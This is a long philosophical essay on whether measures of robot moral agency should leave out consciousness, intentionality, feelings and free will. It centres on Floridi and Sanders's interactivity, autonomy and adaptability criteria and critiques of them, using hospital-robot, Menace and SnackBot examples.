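# Whether Measures of Robot Moral Agency Should Leave Out Consciousness, Intentionality, Feelings and Free Will

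## Moral agency, four mental properties and what it means to exclude them

A moral agent is an entity that can itself act rightly or wrongly. Adult humans are the standard example. A hammer is not a moral agent, because when it hurts someone, the person who swung it did the wrong. Robots are harder to classify. They select among courses of action without a person controlling them, and some of those actions harm or protect people. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether a machine could itself do wrong.

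Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with one another, want to measure moral agency. On 13 March 2023 the organisers of a half-day workshop, *Perspectives on Moral Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked participants which elements should determine a robot's moral agency and how researchers can measure them. They asked because whether a robot counts as a moral agent bears on whom people blame, how far they trust the robot's actions and how much moral influence the robot has over them.

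At the workshop, Kim, Phillips and colleagues (2023) presented one framework that bases moral agency on evidence of autonomy, interactivity, adaptability and a capacity for morally relevant action. It leaves out consciousness, intentionality, feelings and free will, although many philosophers regard at least one of these as indispensable. Excluding them from a measure could therefore be necessary, permissible or mistaken.

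A hospital robot that delivers medicines might check a nurse's order against the patient's weight and earlier doses, detect a likely overdose and withhold the drug. If a pharmacist did this, colleagues would say that the pharmacist had done the right thing. They would blame a pharmacist who withheld a needed drug because of careless arithmetic. It is much less clear that either reaction makes sense towards the robot.

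### Agents, patients and responsibility

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) sets out several rival definitions of moral agency. Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and Watson defines them as those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. The hospital robot might meet the competence part of Watson's definition, at least for the few moral matters it handles, but still fail Haksar's, since hospitals place moral demands on their staff and not on their delivery equipment. Semler requires more than competence, defining a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does.

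Moral agency is easy to confuse with being a moral patient or being morally responsible. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong. An entity is morally responsible for its action if praise or blame for that action is appropriate.

Infants and animals show that an entity can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Philosophers generally take very young children and non-human animals to lack the capacities that responsibility requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes. People can still wrong them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use the case of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and pursues a purpose, yet it deserves no blame for theft, while a camper who tortured it for fun would wrong it. On Semler's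 account, toddlers are agents in the sense that they can act, but they lack moral concepts.

Companies may be moral agents without being moral patients. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the paradigm of a collective legal agent, which owns property, enters contracts and sues in its own name. Being a legal agent does not make a company a moral agent, but Semler observes that theories of group agency often count corporations as moral agents too, without holding that they are conscious. If those theories are right, a company can do wrong even though there is probably nothing in it that anyone could hurt besides its staff and shareholders. The comparison with robots is imperfect because a company contains conscious people, and someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can reply that these people supply it. Formosa and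 colleagues raise the possibility that a robot could be a clearer case. It would be a limited moral agent that nobody could wrong, because being a moral patient requires consciousness and acting morally perhaps does not.

Moral agency and responsibility are also distinct, though how far they can be separated is contested. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes the usual view, that moral agency is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. For example, a pharmacist who withholds a needed drug because somebody falsified the chart is still a moral agent but does not deserve the blame. Anderson and Anderson, whom the paper quotes, separated the two much further in 2007. They argued that a machine could do the morally correct thing and justify it by an acceptable principle without being responsible, and that intentionality and free will matter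 only for responsibility. Others would hold machines responsible because doing so serves social goals, without calling them moral agents.

### The four properties

James Moor's "full ethical agent", as Formosa and colleagues describe it, is a machine that has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well as the ability to act from ethical principles. Debate about the fourth property, feelings, usually concerns particular moral emotions, such as compassion, shame and remorse.

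"Consciousness" can mean phenomenal consciousness or access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Access consciousness is information being available to a system's reasoning, memory and control of action, whether or not the system feels anything. Semler illustrates the difference with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that functions exactly as a human does but has no phenomenal consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand from a hot stove without feeling pain. The hospital robot's estimate of the overdose is available to its planning and memory, so the robot has at least something like access consciousness of it, but it may or may not have phenomenal consciousness. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency, and the dispute is nearly always about phenomenal consciousness.

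Intentionality is the property of being about something, as beliefs, desires and intentions are. A nurse's belief that the dose is safe is about that dose. But in everyday speech and much of psychology, "intentional" means "on purpose". The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz use it that way in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015). In their example, a woman takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75 per cent of people judge that she did so intentionally, but learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room reverses that judgement. Aboutness is wider, since her forgotten belief that the shirt belongs to the shop is about the shirt even though she did not take it on purpose. Finding that people think a robot acted "intentionally" therefore does not show that the robot has states that are about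 anything.

Feelings, in this debate, are experienced emotions and sensations that are pleasant or unpleasant, such as guilt, sympathy and pain. Some writers reserve the word "sentience" for the capacity to have them. Feelings are a part of phenomenal consciousness, so a being cannot have them without it. A being could be conscious and have no feelings, however, because an experience such as seeing a square need not feel good or bad. A measure that drops consciousness as a requirement therefore drops feelings too, but a measure could drop feelings and still require consciousness.

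Free will is the control over one's choices that responsibility is thought to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes it as a significant kind of control over one's actions, but notes little agreement beyond that, including on whether it requires the freedom to do otherwise or a power of self-determination. Malle and Scheutz report that most ordinary people mean only the capacity to choose and to carry out the choice without much obstruction. A robot could plausibly have that capacity. It would be much harder to show that a robot, or a person, has a freedom that is independent of prior causes.

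### The standard view and the functionalist view

Behdadi and Munthe sort most of the debate about machines into two camps. On the standard view, a moral agent must have rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. Deborah Johnson, one of its main proponents, holds that an agent's own desires, beliefs and other intentional states must make up a reason to act and directly cause what its body does. By that test, the hospital robot acts only if it believes the dose is dangerous, wants to prevent the harm, and withholds the dose as a direct result of these states. Johnson holds that computers have no such mental states, so what they do can only resemble action from the outside.

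On the functionalist view, suitable behaviour and reactions are enough for moral agency. A defender of the standard view would treat the same behaviour only as evidence of the capacities that moral agency requires. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave the clearest statement of functionalism in this debate, with interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as their criteria. "Functionalism" here is a view about moral agency only, so someone can hold it and still reject functionalist theories of consciousness or meaning in the philosophy of mind.

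The label covers both behavioural and functional criteria, which need different tests. A behavioural criterion is a condition stated only in terms of what an observer can see from outside the system, for example that the robot withholds the drug whenever the dose is above the safe limit. A functional criterion states what a state or process does within the system, for example that an estimate of the harm to the person is what stops the delivery. An observer on the ward can check the behavioural criterion, but checking the functional one takes well-designed experiments or a look at the software, because a robot that withheld every large order, dangerous or not, might behave for months just like one that estimated harm.

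Behdadi and Munthe doubt that the two camps disagree as much as they suppose. They argue that rationality and moral competence can be understood as dispositions to respond in the right way to the right circumstances, which a machine might have. They also suspect that participants in the debate often mean different things by "moral agency". They propose asking how far machines should take part in practices such as blame, instead of what moral agency requires. That may be sound advice for a hospital writing its rules, but a researcher who wants to report a score for moral agency still has to decide what the score measures.

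### Status, competence and perception

Such a score could measure the robot's status, meaning whether it is a moral agent. It could measure the robot's moral competence, the abilities needed to judge, act and communicate well in moral matters. Or it could measure perceived moral agency, the agency that people attribute to the robot, whether or not it has any.

Malle and Scheutz distinguish moral competence from moral agency. They divide competence into a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication, and they allow that a robot may have some of these and lack others. The hospital robot might be very good at detecting overdoses but unable to explain to the nurse why the drug has not arrived. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* bases its list on what ordinary people expect of one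 another and does not try to define "true" competence.

Competence can be defined more strictly than this. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). If the robot withheld the drug only because the nurse placed the order after midnight, it performed well that night but showed no competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers an even stricter usage, reserving the term for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Competence in that sense may include some of the excluded properties under other names.

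*Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes ten functional criteria for artificial moral agents, but it expressly sets aside whether artificial systems can really be moral agents and considers instead whether their behaviour is good enough for deployment. Leaving phenomenal consciousness out of such an assessment is hardly controversial, whereas leaving it out of a test of whether a system is a moral agent would commit the test's designers to a disputed philosophical position.

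Researchers typically measure perceived moral agency with a questionnaire. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) averaged two ratings from 0 to 100: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A high average is evidence about the people who gave the ratings. The average also combines wrongdoing and responsibility, which some philosophers separate. Anderson and Anderson, for example, allow that a machine could act wrongly without being responsible for it.

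### Four meanings of "exclude"

Excluding consciousness, or any of the other properties, from a measure can mean claiming that the property is not necessary for moral agency. This is a claim about what moral agency is, and it needs philosophical argument. Semler defends it for phenomenal consciousness by arguing that an entity could have each of the capacities that moral agency requires without being conscious.

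Excluding a property can also mean not allowing it as evidence, because nobody can observe it. This is a claim about method, and someone who makes it can still think the property is essential. Behdadi and Munthe discuss a roughly similar proposal by Johansson, which grants that moral agency may well require mental states but says we should treat anyone who shows the observable features that normally indicate those states as if they had them. A hospital could adopt this policy towards its robot and still be unsure whether the robot is a moral agent.

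A researcher might instead leave the property out of the score and record it separately. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* does this for perceptions, scoring the experience that participants attribute to an entity separately from the moral agency they attribute to it. An assessment of the hospital robot could likewise score how it handles dangerous orders and list "phenomenal consciousness: unknown" on a separate line. This commits the assessor to very little, and a reader who thinks consciousness is essential can see that the score leaves it out.

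Finally, a test can replace the property with a functional counterpart. It might replace felt guilt with a process that registers a wrongly withheld dose as the robot's own error, prompts a warning to the ward and makes the same error less likely. It might also replace free will with reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. The test could check, for example, whether the robot would have released the drug if the chart had shown a heavier person. Depending on the property, the counterpart may be the real thing, an adequate substitute or a poor imitation.

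A list of criteria such as autonomy, interactivity and adaptability is compatible with any of these. It is dangerous to conclude that a property is unnecessary for moral agency just because nobody can observe it, since the limits of an instrument do not determine the nature of what it measures.

### Construct validity

This risk concerns what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures the thing it is said to measure (the construct). The idea comes from psychological testing, where, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, researchers needed tests for things they could not verify directly, such as personality. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick added that validity belongs to the meaning people give to the scores, not to the test itself. The same set of medication trials could therefore justify the conclusion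 that a robot handles dangerous orders well without justifying the conclusion that it is a moral agent.

Messick names two main threats. An assessment is too narrow when it misses important parts of the construct. It is too broad when something outside the construct affects the scores, as when a history test is so hard to read that it partly measures reading. One test can have both faults. A test of the hospital robot might omit its ability to justify a refusal and also score it higher for a pleasant voice.

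Which of the two threats applies to consciousness depends on whether moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness. If it does, a measure that leaves consciousness out is too narrow, and a robot could get full marks while lacking something essential. If it doesn't, a measure that gives marks for consciousness is too broad, and two robots that are equally moral agents would get different scores if only one were conscious. More data will not settle the question, because how to interpret the data depends on the answer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says that when one word covers several conceptions, the researcher must settle on a single clear definition for a stated purpose before anyone can validate an instrument against it. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. For example, communication skill is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper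 part of a broader test of mathematical power.

A test that is "too narrow" because it measures too little will often let too many candidates pass. Behdadi and Munthe raise a corresponding difficulty about who passes, which they call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines from practices such as blame may also exclude some people who belong in them, and loosening it to include all those people may let in some machines.

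## Floridi and Sanders's criteria for moral agency without a mind

The best-known account of moral agency without a mind comes from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and Jeff Sanders, a computer scientist. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argued that a computer program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they called "mind-less morality". Floridi revised and restated the argument in a chapter of *The Ethics of Information* (2013). The framework that Kim, Phillips and colleagues presented at the 2023 workshop has the same components.

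### The method of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders begin by borrowing a method of description from computer science. Before classifying a system, an investigator has to say which of its features they are observing. Each feature is an observable, meaning a variable with a definite range of possible values and a statement of what it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

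Floridi gives the example of an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. A collector says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. A hobby mechanic says the engine isn't the original, and an economist says spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car. Each describes it accurately, using different observables. A buyer who cared about both the ownership history and the engine would combine the collector's and mechanic's levels into a more detailed one, which Floridi calls a "lower" level.

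At any level, the values of the observables at a given moment make up the system's state. The system moves from one state to the next according to what Floridi and Sanders call transition rules. Some transitions involve input from the environment or output to it, and others are internal. Whether a transition counts as internal depends on the level. An observer who records only a car's speed sees no outside cause when it accelerates, but one who also records the position of the accelerator pedal sees the car respond to a driver.

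In 1950, Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence. He chose a setting, a conversation through a computer interface, and specified what a machine would have to do in it to count as intelligent. Floridi cites this as a precedent in *The Ethics of Information* and treats "agent" the same way, because attempts to define it once and for all keep failing.

### The three criteria

In the most basic sense, an agent is a part of an environment that affects that environment. An earthquake fits this definition, so Floridi adds three criteria.

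A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, so that a stimulus changes its state. It is autonomous if it can also change state without a stimulus, which means that it must have at least two states. It is adaptable if its interactions can change its transition rules, which determine its next state from its present state and an input. The same state and input can then lead to a different next state than before.

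Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than in ordinary speech, since even a swinging pendulum has it. *The Ethics of Information* sorts a range of cases by what a video camera would record in about 30 seconds:

| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Postbox, mill | Yes | No | No |
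| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juggernaut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice, a human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Juggernaut is the processional wagon of Hindu tradition, which supposedly crushed whatever lay in its path. Only Alice meets all three criteria, so only she is an agent. The rock meets none of them because the film is too short to show erosion. Floridi notes that it would count as interactive if observed over a few centuries.

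Two of the entries are puzzling. Adaptability requires that interactions change the rules, so a solar system that does not interact with anything should be unable to adapt. It is also hard to see how half a minute of film could show a thermostat changing its rules. A few pages later, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat, observed through its inputs and outputs, as neither autonomous nor adaptable. In a 2012 critique of the account, Lucas found the examples especially problematic and worked out a fuller table of how the three properties relate. Anyone who wants to score robots on adaptability needs to know what would count as having it, and these examples leave that unclear, though a defender could replace them without changing the definitions.

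The clearest case is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie, an early researcher in machine learning, described in 1961. Menace has 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead drawn for each of its moves. The operator duplicates those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win. With enough games, Menace stops losing.

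*The Ethics of Information* considers Menace at three levels. Someone who watches one game finds it interactive and autonomous but sees no sign of learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament can tell from the results that its way of choosing moves is changing, so at this level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who also sees the boxes and the operator's manual discovers that the beads are just part of Menace's state, and that fixed instructions in the manual determine how they change after each game. Floridi concludes that at this level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

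That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a remark he makes when he introduces adaptability. He says there that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if an observer can see that a system stores its transition rules as part of its state. Menace's beads seem to be such rules, so it is unclear whether looking inside a learning machine should make it easier or harder to call the machine adaptable.

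### From agents to moral agents

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent capable of such an action as a moral agent. In 2013 Floridi tied good and evil to "metaphysical entropy", roughly the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, but a reader can substitute a more familiar idea of harm without changing the account's structure. Their definition leaves open whether to judge an action by its results or by the intentions behind it.

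Floridi then imagines watching two entities, H and W, through a security camera. Both record a hospital patient's condition, decide for themselves when to change the temperature of the room, and revise their procedures after successful and unsuccessful treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. Both could have done otherwise, and both changed course several times as new information came in. One is a human and the other a program, but the observer cannot tell which is which. *The Ethics of Information* concludes that whoever counts the human as a moral agent must also count the program as one.

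This follows only if the camera captures everything that matters to moral agency. Two banknotes can look identical in a photograph even though one is a forgery. A defender of the standard view will say that the human knows what killing is, and that the camera doesn't record this knowledge. Floridi expects this objection and devotes most of his defence to arguing that nothing of that kind belongs among the observables.

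The hospital robot that checks orders for overdoses shows how the criteria apply. It is interactive because it reads an order and a chart and then releases or holds the drug. It is autonomous in the weak sense if, for example, it reorders its queue as doses fall due, without receiving a new order. Whether it is adaptable depends on its design. If it compares each order with a fixed list of safe limits, it is not adaptable, and so is not an agent at all. If it adjusts its limits whenever a pharmacist overrules it, a nurse who watches it for several months will see it adapt. Since withholding an overdose can save a life, the learning robot is a moral agent at the nurse's level of abstraction.

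The criteria therefore separate two robots that might stop the same overdoses. They would count a mediocre learner as a moral agent, but not a fixed system that never missed an overdose. Under them, a hospital that froze the learning robot's limits as a safety measure would end the robot's moral agency, although its treatment of patients the next day might not change. Learning matters a great deal for predicting what a robot will do next year, but it is less clear why a robot must be able to learn in order to do wrong now.

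### The threshold function

A robot can be a moral agent without being morally good. To judge its conduct, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function, *f*, which takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level and returns a single value. People choose a tolerance, *t*. The agent is morally good at that level if *f* never exceeds *t*, and evil if some action makes *f* exceed *t*.

For a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients, *f* could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, *The Ethics of Information* suggests the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. Floridi considers calling the filter bad if it makes any mistake, but thinks a fixed percentage of mistakes is a more realistic limit for a program that is still learning.

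Suppose the medication robot handles 10,000 orders, lets three overdoses through and wrongly holds 40 safe drugs. That makes 43 errors, or 0.43 per cent, and with a tolerance of 0.5 per cent the robot is morally good. If the hospital decides that a missed overdose is as serious as 20 needless delays, the weighted total rises to 100, or 1 per cent, and the same robot is evil. Floridi acknowledges that people set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement. He also doubts that anyone can reduce all the relevant facts about human agents to numbers. For robots, though, the function can already be used to measure moral performance, and the robot does not need to understand the standard.

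Floridi extends the idea to professional codes. Chess organisations rate humans and programs on the same scale, and he asks whether ethics could do something similar. He goes through sixteen ethical guidelines in the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery and finds that all but one make sense for artificial agents. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding of computing, which he thinks may be too much to expect of human engineers as well.

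### Goals, intentional states and freedom

*The Ethics of Information* answers four objections that the criteria leave out something essential. The objection that artificial agents have no goals is the easiest to answer. Programs already pursue goals in a behavioural sense, so H and W would both meet a goal criterion, and it would not distinguish them. Floridi leaves goals out mainly because he wants to describe good and evil that arise from groups and institutions.

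Others object that a moral agent must mean to do what it does and know that it is doing it. Floridi calls intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition". One of his reasons is that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mind, so an assessment should rest on what an observer can check. This argument, a version of the problem of other minds, is a better reason to leave intentional states out of the evidence than to conclude that moral agency does not require them.

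He also appeals to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of actions depends on their results. He says a consequentialist would still regard humans as moral agents if they were zombies with no goals, feelings or knowledge, because they would still increase or reduce well-being. But a flood also reduces well-being, so a consequentialist who does not want to call the flood a moral agent needs another condition. The dispute is over whether that condition involves a mind.

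Floridi argues that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that this is enough. In his view, they pass the usual practical test because they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But on his own account, a system may look non-deterministic only because the observer has left out the details that determine its next move. The practical test also assumes that the system chooses, and a critic may ask why the robot's selection of "hold" is a choice when a lift's selection of a floor is not. Floridi would answer by appealing again to the three criteria.

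### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi thinks only the remaining objection, that nobody can hold an artificial agent responsible, is strong. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame one, as it would be to scold a phone app. When a program does harm, its owners re-engineer it, but this doesn't punish the program, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river that floods.

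Floridi replies by separating accountability from responsibility. In *The Ethics of Information*, an agent is accountable for something morally qualifiable if the agent is its source, and responsible only if the agent also has the right intentional states. A learning robot that releases an overdose is accountable for it, because the error came from the robot, but it is not responsible. This use of "accountable" is unusual, because in everyday English an accountable person owes somebody an explanation, and the robot does not.

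Even Floridi does not use "accountability" and "responsibility" consistently. He says that accountability is necessary for responsibility, but also that parents may be responsible for how their adult children behave without being accountable for it, and that the same may be true of engineers and their machines. The most charitable reading is that parents and engineers are responsible for what they did themselves, raising the child or designing the machine, and that the child or machine is accountable for the result.

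Floridi gives three examples of moral agents that are not responsible. Small children are too young to bear responsibility, but their parents still evaluate their conduct. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, although the search is a game to them. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after doing all he could to avoid it, so he is the source of those evils but does not deserve blame. Floridi calls it a "juridical fallacy" to insist that only responsible beings can be moral agents, because this reduces all moral assessment to the kind made in a courtroom.

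Floridi's examples do not all support him equally. Oedipus was an ordinary adult who could be responsible for most of what he did, and excusing him for one act does not show that something incapable of responsibility for any act could be a moral agent. Children will become responsible, partly because their parents praise and blame them, as Floridi acknowledges. The example of the rescue dog will persuade people who already think of such dogs as moral agents, but on the standard view the dog does good without acting rightly or wrongly, and the example gives defenders of that view no reason to change their minds.

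The separation has practical uses. Teams write software, managers alter the requirements, and much of the code comes from outside suppliers, so after an accident there may be no individual who deserves the blame. Floridi's vocabulary lets an investigator name the program as the source of the harm and act on it without inventing a culprit. He suggests modifying the program, isolating it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) warns that people could mistake such censure for punishment that deters, and so credit the machine with moral agency it lacks.

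### Spam filters, dogs and octopus arms

Critics often object that the criteria count far too many things as moral agents. Floridi counts email filters as agents, and since people value their email, a filter that blocks an important message does something morally bad. He also discusses SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to fracture a structure. He classifies the paint as an agent when it is described at a level that includes the vibrations but not its inner workings. An alert from the paint on a bridge could save lives, so the paint is a moral agent by his definition. A bear that steals food from campers also qualifies, as does almost any animal that learns.

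In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca discusses the arms of an octopus, which contain about three-fifths of its nervous system. When the animal fetches food, the arm itself determines where to bend, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that an arm is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but is not an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. On this argument, AI systems have the same relationship to the people and organisations that use them.

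A defender could accept that the octopus's arm is a moral agent. Floridi already treats companies as agents made up of other agents, so he can count both the octopus and its parts as agents. He and Sanders accepted from the outset that their view enlarges the class of moral agents, and called this its main "cost", so pointing to odd members of the class is not enough on its own to refute someone who shares their position.

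Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, object that Floridi and Sanders's criteria extend moral agency to more things by removing the concept's content. Their example is a program for hiring or medical diagnosis, whose decisions have serious moral effects although it does not understand justice or harm. They accept that the program plays a moral role but deny that this makes it a moral agent. Brey (2014) calls things that play such a role "moral factors", a term that lets people discuss the moral effects of technology without attributing agency to it.

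This objection is the more serious one for a measure of moral agency. Floridi's definition requires only causing good or evil, which is different from acting rightly or wrongly. When people are told that something is a moral agent, they usually infer that they may blame it or demand that it justify itself. Neither inference holds for an entity that merely passes Floridi's test, and he says so himself about blame. The three criteria could still help an investigator find which device caused an accident.

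### The choice of level

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use Floridi and Sanders's method of abstraction to argue against them. They distinguish the user's view of an artificial agent from the designer's, and imagine a table that controls what the agent does. If nothing can modify the table, they argue, the agent is clearly different from a human being in the designer's view. Such an agent is not a moral agent, in their account, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table and has machine versions of learning and intentionality.

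Floridi can agree with much of this. He says that an artefact's moral agency does not relieve its creator of responsibility, and an agent whose rules never change fails his adaptability criterion. But a large enough table could contain entries for every possible history of pharmacists overruling the medication robot, so that nurses would see the robot "learn" while its designer saw only entries written in advance. The nurses and the designer could then apply Floridi's criteria to the same robot and reach different answers.

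He replies that the argument from the designer's view proves too much. If tracing a machine's behaviour to its designer at some level shows that it is not a moral agent, then neuroscience might one day show that humans are not moral agents either. This reply works well against anyone who thinks a mechanical explanation is enough to rule out agency, but less well against Grodzinsky and colleagues. Their argument concerns a designer who wrote the rules, and neuroscience would reveal causes of human action without revealing a designer. Whether having a designer makes a system unfree is a question about free will.

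Lucas's objection is more fundamental. Floridi speaks of "natural" levels at which learning programs are agents, and Lucas replies that there are no natural levels. He considers the level Floridi uses for moral agency too artificial and too simple to characterise morality.

A defender needs only good reasons for choosing a level of abstraction, even if no level is natural. Floridi says that people always choose a level for some purpose, and that they must justify that purpose. Floridi and Sanders (2004) also address the charge of relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*. Their method allows several descriptions of a system without making them all equally good, because people can compare levels by how much they explain and how well they fit the data. For moral agency, Floridi adds that the right level must include human beings, because they are the standard moral agents. This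 rules out describing people only as collections of neurons. A defender can also insist on judging humans and robots at the same level, rather than judging humans by their behaviour on the ward and robots by their source code.

The constraint still allows too many levels. Human beings would also qualify at a level that included understanding harm or being able to feel guilt. Floridi prefers his own level because an observer can check it and because it covers companies and programs as well as people. Those are good reasons if the purpose is to trace where harm came from, but someone who wants to know whether the robot did wrong will want a level that includes whatever wrongdoing requires. Philosophers already disagreed about what that is, and the method helps them state the disagreement more clearly but doesn't resolve it.

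Floridi holds that a level of abstraction that hides the code suits modern programs, because users have no access to the code. This seems to imply that a company could end its robot's moral agency by publishing the code, at least for people who read it. Figà-Talamanca reads the criteria as describing internal properties that make a system an agent regardless of how anyone interprets it, but this does not fit Menace, which stops being an agent when an observer opens the matchboxes. Researchers who use the criteria should therefore report what the observers could see and for how long. Otherwise, two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same robot without either making a mistake.

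### Floridi's recent work on agency

Floridi continues to defend agency without a mind, now for AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency that solves problems and shapes outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* cites his 2026 chapter "Artificial intelligence as a new form of agency", and Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* mentions his forthcoming book, *Artificial Agency*. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) considers his "agency without intelligence" a valuable functional account, but one that does not cover how a language model's output acquires meaning and standing among people.

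The description in the lecture announcement concerns agency, not moral agency. But combined with the 2004 definition, it implies that an AI system is a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable and its actions can do good or harm. On the standard view, the claim that such systems understand nothing would be a decisive objection to calling them moral agents, but Floridi includes that claim in his description of them.

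*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* considers the 2004 model alongside a 2025 work by Floridi and finds no conflict with its own position, which is that humans can and must take responsibility, that artificial agents cannot, and that humans need the means to steer them. Yet it concludes that only humans should count as moral agents, if the term means those whom society should hold to account. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several writers use "artificial moral agent" in an undemanding sense, taken from software engineering, that raises no questions of rights or responsibilities. A hospital could call its learning robot a moral agent in Floridi's sense, or decline to call it one in the framework's sense. Either way, it would correct the robot and look among its own staff and suppliers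 for someone to hold responsible for the overdose.

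## Whether a measure may use only what can be observed

Floridi and Sanders left intentional states out of their criteria partly because an observer cannot check them. Researchers who have to score a robot have a practical reason to do the same for all four properties. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A usable measure of moral agency relies only on what its user can observe.
2. Nobody can observe consciousness, intentionality, feelings or free will in a robot.
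3. A usable measure of moral agency therefore leaves them out.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, though it concerns only measures and not what moral agency requires.

### SnackBot at three levels

Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, give a version of this argument. Their subject is social agency, which they define as an agent's capacity to support or threaten a person's "face", the public image that people want to protect. But they take their account of agents from Floridi and Sanders, so their conclusions about agents apply to moral agency too. They leave out intentionality, goal-directedness and free will because a typical user cannot observe these in a robot's code or cognitive processes.

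Jackson and Williams then distinguish three levels of abstraction at which people commonly encounter robots. At the user's level, the observables are the robot's behaviour, appearance and voice. At the developer's level, they also include how the robot perceives the world, represents knowledge and selects actions. At the intermediate architecture level, a person knows what parts make up the system, including any remote computers and human operators, but not how each part works. They expect this to be the level of many people who own a robot, or who have just learnt after an experiment how the robot worked.

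Their example is SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks over several months. It moved around by itself, but a human operator picked its destinations, controlled its head and mouth, and chose its lines from prepared scripts. To someone ordering a snack, SnackBot was a social agent. At the architecture level it was not an agent in its own right, because a person controlled it remotely. It was also not an agent at the developer's level, although the robot and its operator together might count as one, since the operator is an agent.

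If SnackBot's own software replaced its operator and produced exactly the same behaviour, the robot might become an agent at the architecture level. It still would not be one at the developer's level, because deterministic algorithms would produce everything it did. Jackson and Williams argue that when such a robot learns, its code updates its state by rules that do not change, so it fails the adaptability criterion. They say the same of deep neural networks, which are not made adaptable by people's inability to fully follow how a network's state leads to its behaviour. A deterministic robot can therefore be an agent for its user but not for its developer.

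The same thing happened to Menace when an observer opened the matchboxes, but for robots this affects what a measure can claim. Jackson and Williams propose that "perceived" moral agency should mean moral agency at the user's level, and "actual" moral agency should mean the same at the developer's level. A measure that uses only what users can observe could not then measure actual moral agency. The proposal also changes the usual meaning of "perceived", because a customer could watch a robot meet all three criteria without attributing any moral agency to it.

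People might also fail the developer's test, a problem Floridi warned of in arguments from the designer's view. Jackson and Williams reply that a level of abstraction that rules out all agency is useless for studying robots. That is reasonable, but they still need to explain why a known mechanism should disqualify SnackBot and not its customers.

### Other minds

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the problem of other minds. Each of us has direct access to one mind at most and has to infer what goes on in others from what they say and do. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, uses this problem against Deborah Johnson's requirement that an agent's own beliefs and desires cause its action. If moral agency required mental states that others could verify, Tollon argues, human beings would not qualify either, and a theory of moral agency has to count human beings as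 moral agents.

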